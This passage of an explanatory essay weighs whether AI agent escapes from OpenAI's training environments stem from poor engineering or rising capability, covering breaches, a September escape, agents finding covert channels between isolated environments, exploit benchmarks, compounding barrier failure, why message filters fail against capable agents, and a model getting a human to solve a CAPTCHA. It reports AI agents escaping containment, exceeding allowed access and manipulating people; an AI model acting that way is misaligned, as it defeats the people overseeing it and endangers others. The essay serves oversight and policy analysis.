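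### Bad engineering or growing ability?

One reading of these incidents is that OpenAI configured its systems badly and that competent engineers can prevent a repeat. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. One internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't understand the significance of this activity, and OpenAI resumed its tests. Some of the fault lay outside the company. The agents used the service of a cloud company called Modal. Its technology chief, quoted in a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), said that a customer had left an entry point open to anyone on the internet and that the agents didn't break Modal's own isolation.

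Training may also help. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, Riley describes a version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI trained to attack only the targets a security researcher has authorised. OpenAI based its safety test for the model partly on the July incident. This is sensible, but a model can pass a test based on that escape and still fail in a new way.

The dispute has reached court. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that put growth ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's case is stronger if better precautions would have worked, and OpenAI looks less careless if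 the problem is hard for everyone. These interests don't make either claim false, and no court has yet ruled on the case.

Events after July support the other reading, that fixed limits fail as ability grows. OpenAI closed many of its agents' routes to the internet that summer but kept a few open for purposes such as logging and authentication. An agent still got out in September. The company then set other agents to search for weaknesses, and they found some in almost all the remaining services, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. They also found a way to exchange information between environments with no network connection between them. In October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several more weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, as UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet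 access* notes. OpenAI fixed the problems its own agents had found. But The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* reports that the company considers the challenge ongoing, and adds that more capable models might find flaws that security teams have missed.

These searches fit the engineering reading too, because OpenAI found and repaired the flaws before an agent in training could use them. A developer has advantages over its agents because it can run the search first, with its best model, and can switch off a connection it doesn't know how to defend. Kapoor and Narayanan's claim that known methods would have stopped the July attack is consistent with everything that has happened since.

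One of OpenAI's tests comes close to measuring whether newer models can defeat defences that stopped older ones. OpenAI gave models recently disclosed flaws in Chrome and in the browser's V8 engine, and counted how often the models could exploit these to run commands of their choice. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 31.5 per cent of attempts, GPT-6.2 Astra in 53.5 per cent, and GPT-6.2 Sol, a lighter and much cheaper model, in 50.5 per cent. But none of the models could break into a fully protected target, and the 15 hardest challenges remained unsolved. OpenAI nevertheless places both GPT-6.2 models at its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, a model can reach that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

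Gains in an agent's ability to get past each barrier multiply across barriers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose an agent has to get past three independent barriers, and each stops it nine times in ten. It escapes in 1 run out of 1,000. If a more capable successor gets past each barrier half the time, it escapes in 125 runs out of 1,000, even though the barriers haven't changed. The developer would need ten such barriers to bring the rate back to about 1 in 1,000. Real barriers also aren't independent, since one stolen password may open several.

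Most of the known escapes relied on faults that engineers could have found beforehand and have since repaired. But the repairs don't last if agents keep improving, so a limit set for one model has to be tested again for the next. A developer that retests thoroughly might keep its limits working for a long time, but a hospital or town council that buys an agent and leaves its settings alone for five years probably won't.

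Some limits should hold up better than others as systems grow more capable. A filter that inspects an agent's messages has to recognise every dangerous one, and a more capable agent can write messages that the filter misses. Running the agent on a computer with no outside connection avoids this problem, because it doesn't depend on recognising dangerous messages. OpenAI moved from filtering towards isolation in October, which required building a substitute internet. Agents sold to customers can't be confined to that substitute, because customers pay for work that changes something in the real world.

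An advisory system has no tools to probe a network, spend from a wallet or switch off a monitor, however capable it becomes, but it can still work through people. *Aren't AIs just tools?* describes an OpenAI model that devised a way to get a human to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep software out. The CAPTCHA did not depend on a password or a network setting, so better network defences would not have strengthened it.
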